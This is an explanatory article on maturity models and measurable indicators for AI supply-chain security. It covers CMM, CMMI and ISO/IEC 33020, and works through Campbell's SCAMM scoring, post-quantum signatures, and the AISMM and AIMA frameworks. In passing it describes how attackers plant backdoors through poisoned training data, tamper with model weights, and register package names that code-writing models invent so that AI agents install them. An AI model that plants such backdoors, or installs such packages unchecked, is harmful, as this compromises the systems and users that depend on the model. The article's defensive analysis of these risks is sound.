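# Maturity models and measurable indicators for security in AI organisations

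## What is a maturity model, and what is an AI supply chain?

A maturity model is a set of ordered levels, with rules for deciding which level an organisation, process or product has reached. The levels usually range from work that people improvise to work that they measure and keep improving. Engineers developed the idea for software in the 1980s, and security specialists adopted it later. Most maturity models for AI, including the Supply Chain Assurance Maturity Model, date from 2025 and 2026.

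An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, hardware and services that a developer uses to build an AI system, and the organisations that supply them. Most developers control only a small part of their supply chain. A security maturity model for AI supply chains grades how firmly an organisation has established practices that protect its supply chain, such as checking downloaded models and restricting access to servers.

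### What one AI company depends on

Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone may copy. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own archive of insurance claims and sells access to the result over the internet, though very little of that product is its own work.

The company owns the claims in the training data, but the base model learned from text that somebody else gathered, much of it from the web, and the company will probably never see that text. An attacker can plant material on web pages that a developer's crawler will later collect. A few carefully made examples can be enough to leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, according to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, which is a project of the standards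 body OASIS.

The base model is a large file of numbers. Someone can alter it in storage or in transit, or can take a genuine model, fine-tune it on poisoned data and post the result under a familiar name. Some file formats also allow a model to carry code that runs when a user loads the file.

To train and serve the model, the company installs libraries, which are packages of code that other people write and update. Installing a library also installs the other libraries it depends on. In December 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. It had the same name as a real component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and stole data from the machines of people who installed it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British firm Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, lists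 this among several past attacks on different layers of the chain.

The supply chain also includes the build system, the machines and scripts that turn code, data and weights into the released product. Whoever controls it can change a release without touching the source code that engineers review. In the best-known case of a release that was tampered with, which did not involve AI, intruders put malicious code into a 2020 update from the software company SolarWinds. The company then distributed it to thousands of networks through its ordinary update channel.

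Finally, the company rents processors and storage from a cloud provider. A wrong storage setting could let an insider edit the weights, and the specialised chips need their own drivers and firmware, which may have flaws. The chip makers have suppliers too. In 2018, malware infected TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips for AI, through a supplier's software.

Few organisations have full visibility of their AI supply chain. In the survey for the Plexal and Oxford paper, about 14 of the 18 respondents (78%) said theirs was limited or partial. The respondents came from 13 organisations and had all signed up for a workshop on the subject, so the figure is consistent with the description above but is not an estimate for the industry.

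Specialists also disagree on how to divide the chain. The Coalition for Secure AI uses four parts (data, model, application, infrastructure), while Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre use five layers that run from hardware to the user interface. The choice affects what gets assessed, because each area that assessors score separately is a dimension of the maturity model, and an area that nobody has listed gets no score.

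### Provenance, signatures, attestation and bills of materials

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a model, dataset or program came from and how its makers produced it. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest with the version and origin of each source, checksums, token counts and every transformation applied. It also recommends that developers protect their record of the proportions of each type of source (for example, 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums), because anyone who could change them unnoticed could bias the model. The company in the example can keep such a record for its insurance claims, but for the base model it depends on what the original developer published.

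A digital signature shows that a file comes from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since it was signed. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a private key. The recipient computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. If a single weight has changed, the check fails. But a signature shows nothing about what happened before the signing. SolarWinds itself shipped the tampered update, so verifying its origin would have shown customers only that it came from SolarWinds.

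An attestation is a signed statement that others can check, about an artefact or the environment in which it was made. A build system might attest that it produced this file, on this date, from this source code and this base model. How reliable the statement is depends on who signed it. One from a build service that the company's engineers cannot alter is better evidence than one an engineer typed.

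A bill of materials is a structured list of the components of a program or AI system. For an AI system, it covers models and datasets as well as libraries. When researchers announce a flaw in a library, a company with a current list can check whether it uses that library. But the list only records which components are present, so a poisoned model can appear in it under its correct name and version.

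All of these leave evidence that an assessor can measure, such as the share of a company's models that are signed. An indicator is a measurable sign that a practice is in place. Maturity models grade how consistently an organisation keeps up its practices, since signing every release for three years, through staff changes and missed deadlines, is much harder than signing one model once.

### From software contractors to ISO/IEC 33020

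The Capability Maturity Model for software (CMM) began in November 1986, when the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, started work on a way for the US government to assess its software contractors. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) traces the model's levels to Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free* (1979), which described five stages through which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM adapted these stages to software under Watts Humphrey, who then took them to the institute. A questionnaire came out in 1987, and too many people treated it as the whole model. The full CMM followed in 1991.

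The CMM grades process maturity, the extent to which an organisation effectively defines, manages, measures and controls the way it works. Each of its five levels except the first has a set of key process areas, and an organisation must achieve all the goals of an area to satisfy it. The scale is ordinal, so level 4 is above level 2 but does not represent twice the maturity.

Paulk and colleagues argue that organisations cannot usefully skip levels. A firm without basic project management may write an excellent engineering process but will abandon it as soon as a deadline gets close. A firm that starts measuring before its teams share a common process collects numbers that nobody can compare. For instance, if each team in the example company defines "signed model" differently, the company-wide share of signed models means very little. Paulk and colleagues estimate that moving from level 1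 to level 2 can take several years, and each later step about two.

Levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, were based on much less evidence than the lower levels. They were "relatively unknown territory" in 1993, with too few examples to generalise from, and the institute defined them largely by analogy with other industries. Its engineers expected higher levels to bring benefits in cost, schedule and quality, but did not list security among them.

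CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), extended the approach beyond software and is still in use. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) covers version 4.0, which came out in July 2026 with an AI view. That view adds AI-related material to all 31 of the model's practice areas and reports on eight domains, including security and suppliers, according to *CMMI Institute launches new AI Maturity AIM model*, a press release from ISACA, the institute's parent association. Carnegie Mellon and the consultancy Accenture have launched a separate model of AI adoption, as Jamison reported in *Accenture, Carnegie Mellon Launch AI Adoption Maturity Model* (2026).

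In November 2026 the Indian IT company Infosys became the first organisation to reach level 5 of the CMMI AI model. The assessor, a licensed partner called Benchmarked, sampled more than 1,000 projects, according to Lagonsin's *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5* (2026). The assessment covered how Infosys governs and measures its use of AI in software engineering and service delivery, so it is weak evidence about the security of any particular model. Both Infosys and Benchmarked had taken part in the pilot programme that ISACA describes.

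International standards bodies applied the same idea to the single process. In their standard 33020, which replaces part of an older series, ISO/IEC (2019) define six capability levels, counting from zero. Put beside the CMM, they look like this:

| Level | CMM: a whole organisation | ISO/IEC 33020: one process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Incomplete: the process fails to achieve its purpose |
| 1 | Initial: ad hoc, success depends on individuals | Performed: the process achieves its purpose |
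| 2 | Repeatable: projects track cost and schedule and can repeat earlier successes | Managed: people plan, monitor and adjust the process and control its documents |
| 3 | Defined: projects adapt one standard process | Established: people follow a defined process, assure it and improve it |
| 4 | Managed: the organisation sets and measures quantitative goals | Predictable: people use data to find and correct causes of variation |
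| 5 | Optimizing: measured feedback drives constant improvement | Innovating: people look for new methods and test their effect |

"Managed" is level 4 in one column and level 2 in the other, so readers need to know which model a level comes from to interpret its name or number.

A company's process for checking downloaded models before use could be at any of five levels. At level 1, someone at the company does the check and it works. At level 2, the check is someone's job, with a plan and records. At level 3, all teams follow one procedure, adapted where necessary, and someone confirms that they do. At level 4, the company has data on failed and missed checks and knows what causes them. At level 5, it tries new methods and measures whether they improve the check.

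To find the level, an assessor rates up to nine attributes of the process as not achieved (up to 15%), partially achieved (up to 50%), largely achieved (up to 85%) or fully achieved (over 85%). Each rating is a judgement, so the percentages are less exact than they look. ISO/IEC add that a level shows what an organisation is capable of, but does not guarantee that it will work that way.

### One level or a profile

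The CMM is a staged model, in which each level has a fixed set of requirements and the organisation receives a single number. A continuous model scores each area separately. *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, from 2010, has 22 process areas and offered both approaches. In the continuous version, an organisation picks the areas that matter to it and earns a capability level in each, which produces a profile. In the staged version, each area belongs to a maturity level, with seven areas at level 2, eleven at level 3, and two each at levels 4 and 5.

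A set of rules converts a profile into a single level. For maturity level 2, all seven areas of that level must reach capability level 2 or 3. For maturity level 3, all eighteen areas of levels 2 and 3 must reach capability level 3, and so on. An organisation with the top score in 21 areas but a capability level of 1 in managing supplier agreements would therefore be at maturity level 1. This is a weakest-link rule, under which the lowest-scoring dimension, rather than the average, sets the overall level. It suits supply chains, where an attacker needs only one way in, but it discards nearly all the detail in the profile. Organisations accept this because a single number lets a buyer compare suppliers that would otherwise have chosen different areas to score.

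Maturity models also differ in where their contents come from. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two models for software security programmes. OWASP SAMM is prescriptive and sets out what an organisation should do, while BSIMM is descriptive and records activities observed in companies. The CMM's developers used these terms differently, calling it descriptive and "not prescriptive" because it leaves an organisation free to choose its methods. But it fixes the goals and the order in which to reach them, so it is largely prescriptive in practice for a contractor whose customer demands level 3.

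### What a level is a level of

People often use maturity models alongside control catalogues, certifications and risk assessments, and sometimes mistake one for another. For example, a company might verify the signature on every model it downloads. A control catalogue may list this check among the safeguards the company could adopt. A certification auditor makes a yes-or-no decision about whether the company conforms to a stated standard. In a risk assessment, the company estimates how likely a tampered model is and how much harm it would do. A maturity assessor examines how well established the check is by asking whether all teams do it, whether anyone would notice if they stopped, and whether it has improved.

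An organisation can satisfy an auditor with practices that are still immature. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) audited a fictional operator of autonomous vehicles against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and found that 89.9% of the audit items conformed. They then scored the maturity of the practice behind each item, and only 34.3% of the conforming items reached their high-assurance category (between 22.4% and 46.2% under other definitions of it). Because the operator was fictional, these percentages do not show how often this happens in real audits. Surve and colleagues also stress that neither an audit nor a maturity score replaces technical testing of the system.

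What a scheme grades matters just as much. CMMI and OWASP SAMM grade an organisation or its security programme. The Common Criteria and AgentStripes grade a product. Under the Common Criteria, a licensed laboratory does the evaluation, while AgentStripes places a single released version of an AI agent on a scale of eight levels. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, grades an individual build and its signed provenance.

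A grade for one of these does not carry over to the others. The example company could hold a respectable organisational level and still ship a release that bypassed the build system because it was rushed out to end an outage. It could also produce a build with a complete and accurate provenance record that still contains a backdoor, because an attacker had poisoned the base model.

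## How does an assessment turn evidence into a level?

The Supply Chain Assurance Maturity Model (SCAMM) is a good worked example because its author published the whole calculation, so anyone can repeat it. Robert Campbell, an independent researcher, proposed it in March 2026 and published the full version in a journal that May. In the procedure Campbell (2026) describes in *AI Supply Chain Security*, an assessor measures sixteen things, mostly as shares between 0 and 1, and combines them into four scores, one for each dimension. The assessor then compares the scores with a table of thresholds, each of which is the lowest score a given level allows on one dimension.

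### Post-quantum and hybrid signatures

SCAMM's upper levels depend on the kind of digital signature an organisation uses. Most signatures today come from algorithms such as RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519, which cryptographers call classical. These signatures are secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could work it out, and its owner could then sign a tampered model in somebody else's name.

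A post-quantum signature uses an algorithm that cryptographers expect to withstand attacks by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. SCAMM relies on two that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised. The security of ML-DSA depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, so Campbell considers it the more conservative choice for archives. Its signatures are much larger, at 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 3,309 bytes for the usual version of ML-DSA and 64 for Ed25519.

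To make a hybrid signature, the publisher signs the same file with both a classical algorithm and a post-quantum one. Up-to-date software accepts the file only if both signatures are valid, so an attacker would have to break both algorithms to get a forged file accepted. Older software can still check the classical signature alone, but then it has only classical protection.

### The five levels

Campbell defines each level by what an organisation does, and each one builds on the level below.

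| Level | Name | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | Has no standard provenance records, signs no models or datasets and does not verify models from outside |
| 2 | Documented | Keeps partial provenance records, checks outside models by hand, signs some models with classical signatures and has begun to plan for post-quantum ones |
| 3 | Cryptographically verified | Keeps complete provenance records, puts a classical signature on every model artefact, verifies integrity automatically and has basic attestation, such as build verification |
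| 4 | PQC-safe (PQC is post-quantum cryptography) | Puts a hybrid signature on every artefact and produces post-quantum attestations for training and deployment |
| 5 | Continuously attested | Uses only post-quantum signatures on artefacts in operation and verifies models continuously while they run |

Campbell recommends at least Level 4 for national security, defence and critical infrastructure. A software vendor that replaces its model every six months could start at Level 2 and aim for Level 3. Campbell believes many organisations now adopting AI quickly are at Level 1, but the paper contains no assessments of real organisations.

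### From counts to four scores

The dimension called provenance completeness covers how much of each artefact's history the organisation has on record. Cryptographic integrity covers signatures and certificates (a certificate ties a public key to its owner). Pipeline attestation covers signed evidence about the environments in which the organisation builds, trains and runs its models, and lifecycle governance covers the management of all this. Each dimension has between three and five sub-indicators, with these default weights:

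| Dimension | Sub-indicator | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance completeness | Model metadata coverage | 0.20 |
| | Pre-training dataset lineage coverage | 0.30 |
| | Pre-trained model dependency coverage | 0.20 |
| | Fine-tuning artefact coverage | 0.20 |
| | Deployment packaging dependency coverage | 0.10 |
| Cryptographic integrity | Share of artefacts with post-quantum signatures | 0.40 |
| | Share with hybrid signatures | 0.20 |
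| | Certificate-chain validity rate | 0.20 |
| | Cryptographic agility readiness | 0.20 |
| Pipeline attestation | Build attestation coverage | 0.40 |
| | Training pipeline attestation coverage | 0.30 |
| | Deployment and runtime attestation cadence | 0.30 |
| Lifecycle governance | Audit trail completeness | 0.30 |
| | Risk analysis frequency | 0.20 |
| | Mitigation plan currency | 0.20 |
| | Zero Trust controls alignment | 0.30 |

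Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace one algorithm with another without redesigning the system around it. Zero Trust is a security approach in which no user, device or file is trusted until it has been checked.

The score for a dimension is a weighted sum:

$$D_k = \sum_j w_{k,j}\, i_{k,j}$$

Here $k$ stands for one of the four dimensions and $j$ for one of its sub-indicators. The assessor measured a value $i_{k,j}$ from 0 to 1 for that sub-indicator, which has weight $w_{k,j}$. The weights within a dimension sum to 1, so the score $D_k$ also lies between 0 and 1.

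Suppose the company that fine-tunes models on insurance claims now has ten of them. It has metadata and fine-tuning records for all ten, verified records of the upstream model for eight, and packaging records for five. It knows the lineage of the pre-training data for only two. Its provenance score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.67.

The Level 3 threshold for provenance is 0.70, so the company is at Level 2. If it obtained the lineage for one more model, it would score exactly 0.70 and reach Level 3. But only the developer of the base model can supply that information, and Campbell concedes that many commercial models come without the documentation that Level 3 requires. The score therefore depends partly on what the company's suppliers disclose.

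The sub-indicators for risk analysis frequency and attestation cadence measure how often something is done, and Campbell gives no rule for converting them into a number between 0 and 1. The agility score has no scale either. Assessors therefore have to choose their own values, which can change the result. Suppose a company has perfect build and training attestation and re-verifies its running models once a month. An assessor who values the monthly cadence at 0.4 will calculate an attestation score of 0.82, below the Level 4 threshold of 0.85, while one who values it at 0.6 will get 0.88.

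### From four scores to one level

These are the thresholds:

| Level | Provenance | Cryptography | Attestation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Campbell applies a weakest-link rule to them:

$$L_{\text{org}} = \max\{L : D_k \ge \tau_{L,k} \text{ for every } k\}$$

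The organisation's level, $L_{\text{org}}$, is the highest level $L$ from 1 to 5 at which all four of its scores meet their thresholds, where $\tau_{L,k}$ (tau) is the threshold for dimension $k$ at level $L$. Campbell explains where the weights come from but not how the thresholds were derived.

In the paper's example, an organisation scores 0.95 on provenance, 0.92 on cryptography, 0.88 on attestation and 0.93 on governance, for an average of 0.92. It is at Level 4 because all four scores are above 0.85. Campbell names attestation as the weakness that keeps it from Level 5, but that diagnosis is incomplete. Level 5 requires at least 0.95 on all four, and cryptography and governance also fall short. Raising only the attestation score to 0.95 would leave the organisation at Level 4.

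Less even scores show why the assessment doesn't use the average. An organisation with 0.95 on provenance, cryptography and governance but 0.30 on attestation averages 0.79. The four thresholds for Level 3 average 0.65, so an averaging rule would place it at Level 3. The weakest-link rule places it at Level 2, and would place it at Level 1 if it scored 0.29 on attestation. The lower placement makes sense because the organisation has little evidence about the systems that produced its models. An intruder in those systems could produce a tampered model with a valid signature and a tidy record, much as happened at SolarWinds.

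But the rule can also rank organisations oddly. An organisation with perfect scores on three dimensions and 0.29 on attestation is at Level 1, below one that only just meets the Level 2 thresholds and averages 0.43. Many buyers would sensibly prefer the Level 1 supplier. The comparison with a chain also suits some dimensions better than others, because an attacker can directly exploit an unprotected build system but not an overdue risk analysis. The four scores should therefore always accompany the level.

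Within each dimension, SCAMM still uses an average, which can hide a serious gap. A company with no build attestation but perfect marks for the other two attestation sub-indicators scores 0.60, above the Level 3 threshold of 0.55. It can also have no lineage for any of its pre-training data and score 0.70 on provenance, enough for Level 3. Yet by definition a Level 3 organisation has complete provenance records and basic build verification. Setting a minimum for each sub-indicator, as CMMI does for its process areas, would prevent this.

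### Where the scores contradict the definitions

An assessor can assign an organisation a level by reading the level definitions or by calculating the scores. The two methods should agree, but for cryptography they often do not.

Take an organisation that puts a classical signature on every artefact, as the Level 3 definition requires, and has no post-quantum signatures. It gets 0 for post-quantum signatures and 0 for hybrid ones, because a hybrid signature includes a post-quantum one. Even with perfect marks for certificates and agility, its cryptography score is

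0.40 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.40.

Level 3 requires 0.65, so the organisation cannot rise above Level 2, however well it signs and verifies its models. It may even be at Level 1, because Campbell's table linking requirements to indicators describes the certificate sub-indicator as validation of post-quantum certificate chains. If that description applies, an organisation that uses only classical cryptography also scores 0 on this sub-indicator, and its maximum score drops to 0.20, below the Level 2 threshold.

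The definition of Level 2 has a similar problem. It describes an organisation that signs some of its models and has only begun to plan for post-quantum signatures. Such an organisation would need perfect marks for both certificates and agility to reach 0.40, so in practice it would usually be placed at Level 1. To reach Level 3, an organisation with perfect marks on those two would also need hybrid signatures on about 42% of its artefacts, although the definition of Level 3 does not mention hybrid signatures.

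The opposite problem appears at the top of the scale. By definition, a Level 5 organisation uses only post-quantum signatures, so it gets 0 for hybrid signatures and can score at most 0.80, below the 0.85 needed for Level 4. An organisation that met the Level 4 definition and then dropped its classical signatures, as Level 5 requires, would fall to Level 3. To score 0.95, it would need to keep hybrid signatures on at least three quarters of its artefacts.

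This calculation counts a hybrid signature in both rows of the table, as post-quantum and as hybrid. If an assessor counted each artefact in only one row, no organisation could score more than 0.80, and Levels 4 and 5 would be unreachable. Campbell's written description of the indicators avoids this problem by treating "PQC-safe or hybrid signatures" as a single measure. If the table did the same, with a weight of 0.60, an organisation with only post-quantum signatures could score 1. The purely classical organisation could still score no more than 0.40.

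For governance, the written indicators and the table have little in common. In the text, Campbell lists four:

- whether the organisation's Zero Trust system uses the supply chain risk scores
- whether every update to a deployed model goes through signing and attestation again
- whether policy blocks unverified models from outside
- whether tools detect unauthorised changes to models or their records

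Of the governance indicators in the text, only Zero Trust appears in the table, alongside audit trails, risk analyses and mitigation plans. A company assessed with the table could score 1 for governance while its engineers deployed any model they liked from a public website. The text indicators are closer to what an attacker would encounter, and Campbell says they separate Level 5 from Level 4, but an assessor who uses the table never measures most of them. The mismatch is smaller in cryptography, where the text includes key management and the table has agility instead.

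The paper's history probably explains much of this. Campbell's preprint of *AI Supply Chain Security*, posted in March 2026, has the same five levels and written indicators, but no formula, weights or thresholds. Campbell added the scoring during revision, after the definitions were finished.

The weights also do not quite follow Campbell's rule that a sub-indicator weighs more if it satisfies more classes of requirement. Build attestation has no row in the table that links requirements to indicators, but its weight is 0.40, as high as any in the model. Runtime attestation has two rows and a weight of 0.30.

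An organisation may change the weights to suit its sector if it documents the change and keeps the weakest-link rule. Campbell promises recommended weights for particular sectors, but the paper does not include any. Custom weights could resolve the conflict at Level 5, for example by moving the weight for hybrid signatures to post-quantum ones. They also make it easy for an organisation to raise its level without improving anything. Suppose a company scores 0.95 for build attestation, 0.95 for training attestation and 0.10 for runtime attestation. With the default weights, its attestation score is about 0.70, enough for Level 3. If it cuts the weight of runtime attestation to 0.10 and gives the other two 0.45 each, the score rises to about 0.87, enough for Level 4. A buyer comparing two suppliers by their SCAMM levels therefore needs to know the weights each one used.

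### How much should post-quantum signatures count?

Post-quantum and hybrid signatures together make up 0.60 of the cryptography score, so a low score on them can limit the whole organisation's level under the weakest-link rule.

Campbell's main argument for this emphasis is that AI models and their records can be needed for longer than the signatures protecting them stay secure. A model in a defence or healthcare system may run for years, and its provenance records may have to be verifiable for decades. Campbell warns of "harvest now, forge later" attacks, in which attackers collect signed models now and forge signatures when quantum computers arrive. The name comes from a better-known threat, in which spies record encrypted messages now to decrypt them later.

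The comparison only partly holds. Once somebody has recorded an encrypted message, its owner cannot take it back. A forger gains much less from collecting files early, because forging a signature requires only the public key, which is usually available. A model's owner can also re-sign it with a new algorithm and tell users to reject the old one, as long as this happens before anyone can forge the old signatures. The danger is greater where this switch is difficult, as with equipment in the field that can check only one kind of signature, or old records whose date and origin somebody may dispute. Campbell accepts that an unregulated company which retires its models within a year may not need post-quantum signatures at all.

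The signatures add little to a model's size or to the time needed to verify it. Campbell calculates that a hybrid signature, with its certificates and formatting, adds about 11.8 kilobytes to a model of any size. Checking the ML-DSA part takes 54 microseconds, while hashing a 14-gigabyte model takes about 28 seconds in software. Hardware is the larger burden, because many organisations keep their signing keys in security chips and modules, and most of those in use cannot yet run the new algorithms. Campbell expects a gradual replacement to take more than three years.

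News from December 2026 strengthens the case for moving away from classical cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods used on the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Campbell's argument was about quantum computers, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) now describes these discoveries as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" (advisory quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Organisations can therefore no longer assume that classical algorithms will be safe until somebody builds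 a quantum computer.

It is less clear how far this applies to signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms, and in the passage Tsai quotes, the NSA warns about adversaries collecting encrypted information, which is a threat to secrecy. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, which includes all the classical signatures Campbell names. But he was advising people on what to prepare for and did not describe the findings.

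In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on module lattices, which underlie the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA. The attack is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which are far from practical. The group expects researchers to improve the new attack. It advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, to combine algorithms with different mathematical foundations, and to design systems so that they can quickly replace any algorithm.

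This advice supports SCAMM's scoring table over its definition of Level 5. An organisation that drops its classical signatures and relies on ML-DSA alone has no second algorithm if somebody breaks ML-DSA. Two post-quantum signatures, one ML-DSA and one SLH-DSA, would fit the group's advice well without depending on classical algorithms, but they would earn nothing in the hybrid row because Campbell defines a hybrid as one classical signature and one post-quantum signature. Agility may also deserve more than its 0.20. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, called it "the real measure of readiness", but it is one of the sub-indicators for which SCAMM has no scale.

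Recent attacks on AI supply chains are the best argument against putting so much emphasis on post-quantum signatures. In the incidents that Campbell collected, attackers uploaded malicious packages, exploited flaws in model-serving software, or got into a build process. None of them broke a signature algorithm. In December 2024, for instance, a release of the computer-vision library Ultralytics contained a cryptocurrency miner that was not in the project's public source code. If the project's build system had signed that release with ML-DSA, the signature would have been valid.

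For a defence contractor the emphasis is reasonable, because the NSA is already moving national security systems to post-quantum algorithms and Campbell wrote Level 4 with the NSA's timetable in mind. For most other companies, a single level mixes up whether the company signs and checks its models reliably today with whether its signatures will still be secure in ten years. A company that uses classical signatures and checks every model can get the same level as one that checks only a few. Separate results would be more informative, and the PKI Consortium, the industry group behind *Adopting the Model*, already has a maturity model just for post-quantum cryptography, which organisations can use to evaluate their suppliers.

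### What nobody has tested yet

Campbell acknowledges that nobody has validated SCAMM in practice. The model comes from a review of 54 standards, policy documents, academic papers and incident reports, which Campbell selected without a second reviewer. The values in the two scoring tables matter because the model's intended uses include authorisation packages for government systems.

Campbell plans three tests. The first is to build the signing and attestation system and measure its speed. The second is to fill in Campbell's bill of materials for a sample of public models and see which information their developers have failed to provide. The third is an expert study of SCAMM itself using the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing a summary of the others' answers. Participants from defence, healthcare and regulated businesses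 will examine the definitions of the dimensions, the default weights and the thresholds for each level. Campbell also wants to find out whether different assessors reach the same result from the same evidence.

The expert study could well lead to better numbers. Participants who tried the scoring on a company with only classical signatures would soon find the conflict at Level 3. But a panel could agree that 0.85 is a sensible threshold without knowing whether organisations above it are harder to attack. A more direct test would be to have a team of friendly attackers tamper with models and count how many cases the system detects. Campbell recommends such tests as future work, but none of the three plans includes them.

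## What should be measured?

None of SCAMM's sixteen sub-indicators measures how quickly a company would respond to a break-in. Other maturity models treat incident response as a separate dimension, so the same company can score well under one model and poorly under another. A model's designers have to decide which areas to score, and then which signs to look for in each.

### Choosing the dimensions

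The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) is for companies that use AI across their business. The alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, released it in May 2026. AISMM grades a company's whole programme for securing AI, and the alliance has separate tools for judging a single AI project. Its twelve dimensions, which the alliance calls categories, fall into three domains:

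- Foundational: governance, organisation management (the technical enforcement of governance decisions), identity and access management, and security monitoring
- Structural: the security of infrastructure, models, applications and data
- Procedural: risk and provider assessment; AI-supported development and supply chain security; privacy, compliance and audit; and incident response

The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. From Level 2 upwards, every category has one to three control objectives per level, for a total of 48 to 144. These objectives serve as the model's indicators. Level 1 has none, because a company at that level has no AI-specific security to measure. Companies set a target for each category, so the result is a profile. The alliance advises against aiming for Level 5 in most categories, since the last step is expensive and the reduction in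 risk often doesn't justify the expense.

Each control objective also has a label for the deployment types it applies to. A self-hosted model runs on the company's own infrastructure. With platform-as-a-service (PaaS), the company reaches a model through a cloud provider's managed service. With API/SaaS, it calls the model developer's service directly or uses an AI feature in software it rents. A company that uses only API/SaaS can leave out objectives that apply only to the other two.

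The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, based its AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) on SAMM, its older model for software security, but intended AIMA to cover the responsible use of AI as well as security. AIMA has eight domains, according to SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*. Design, implementation, verification and operations follow the life of a system, and the other four are governance, data management, privacy, and responsible AI principles such as fairness and transparency. Each domain has three levels, above a Level 0 for organisations that do nothing appreciable.

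| Area | AISMM | AIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data security: training data, access to the data a model retrieves, detection of poisoning | Data management: quality, integrity and training data; also a domain for privacy |
| Models | Model security: approval, fixed versions, integrity, provenance | No separate domain; design, implementation and verification cover the AI system as a whole |
| Software | Application security; development and supply chain, including bills of materials and library scanning | Implementation: secure build, deployment and defect management |
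| Suppliers | Risk and provider assessment: selection, regular reassessment, a register of approved providers | No separate domain |
| Identity | Identity and access management for people, AI agents and their tools | No separate domain |
| Monitoring | Security monitoring: prompts, responses and agents' actions | Operations: event management |
| Incident response | A separate category, with plans for AI-specific attacks | Operations: incident management |
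| Governance | Governance; organisation management; privacy, compliance and audit | Governance; responsible AI principles |

An AIMA assessor may well ask about suppliers or user accounts while examining another domain, but the company gets no separate score for them.

The right set of dimensions depends mostly on whether an organisation builds models or uses them. A developer that trains its own models chooses the data, runs the training machines and releases the weights. It needs scores for those steps, and AIMA's domains follow them fairly closely. A bank that rents an AI assistant for its staff controls none of those steps, but it can choose the provider, limit which documents the assistant may read, monitor what it does and plan for a break-in at the provider. AISMM has a category for each of these tasks. The company that fine-tunes a model on insurance claims is both a user and a builder,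 so it needs to assess the supplier of its base model as well as its own training.

The Cloud Security Alliance similarly says that OWASP's work takes the viewpoint of developers and application security engineers, while AISMM takes that of the person who runs the security programme.

A single category for AI-supported development and the supply chain may be too little for companies that write a lot of software. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) makes this objection and cites 2025 research in which roughly 20% of the packages that code-writing models recommended did not exist. Attackers register the invented names and wait for an AI agent to install the packages. A company with no defence against this would lose marks in one of AISMM's twelve categories. Cycode sells tools for this problem, but the objection applies to any maturity model whose users average the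 categories, because each added category reduces the weight of the others. Under a weakest-link rule, each added category can lower the overall level.

Cycode counts five independent maturity models for AI released between August 2025, when OWASP's AIMA came out, and June 2026. The latest, also from OWASP, puts nine tiers of AI adoption on one axis and five levels of governance on the other. A few of the 45 combinations carry a warning not to deploy below governance level 3. The governance level a company needs therefore depends on what AI it runs, which a single scale of levels cannot show.

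### Indicators that separate the levels

Each dimension needs indicators. AISMM uses control objectives, and FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, uses Key Security Indicators. The Cloud Security Alliance chose control objectives for AISMM that distinguish one maturity level from another. For example, if nearly every company from Level 2 to Level 5 has a written AI policy, having one doesn't help distinguish Level 3 from Level 4, however sensible the policy is.

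One of AISMM's indicators for Level 2 is "manual reconciliation across three sources". A company might do this by comparing its purchase records, cloud bills and network logs to find AI services that appear in one but not the others. The alliance reasons that a company doing this by hand has a repeatable practice but not yet a defined one. Although the indicator helps identify a company at Level 2, the alliance deliberately left it out of its AI Controls Matrix, the catalogue of safeguards that companies should have, because no company should be content with doing the job by hand.

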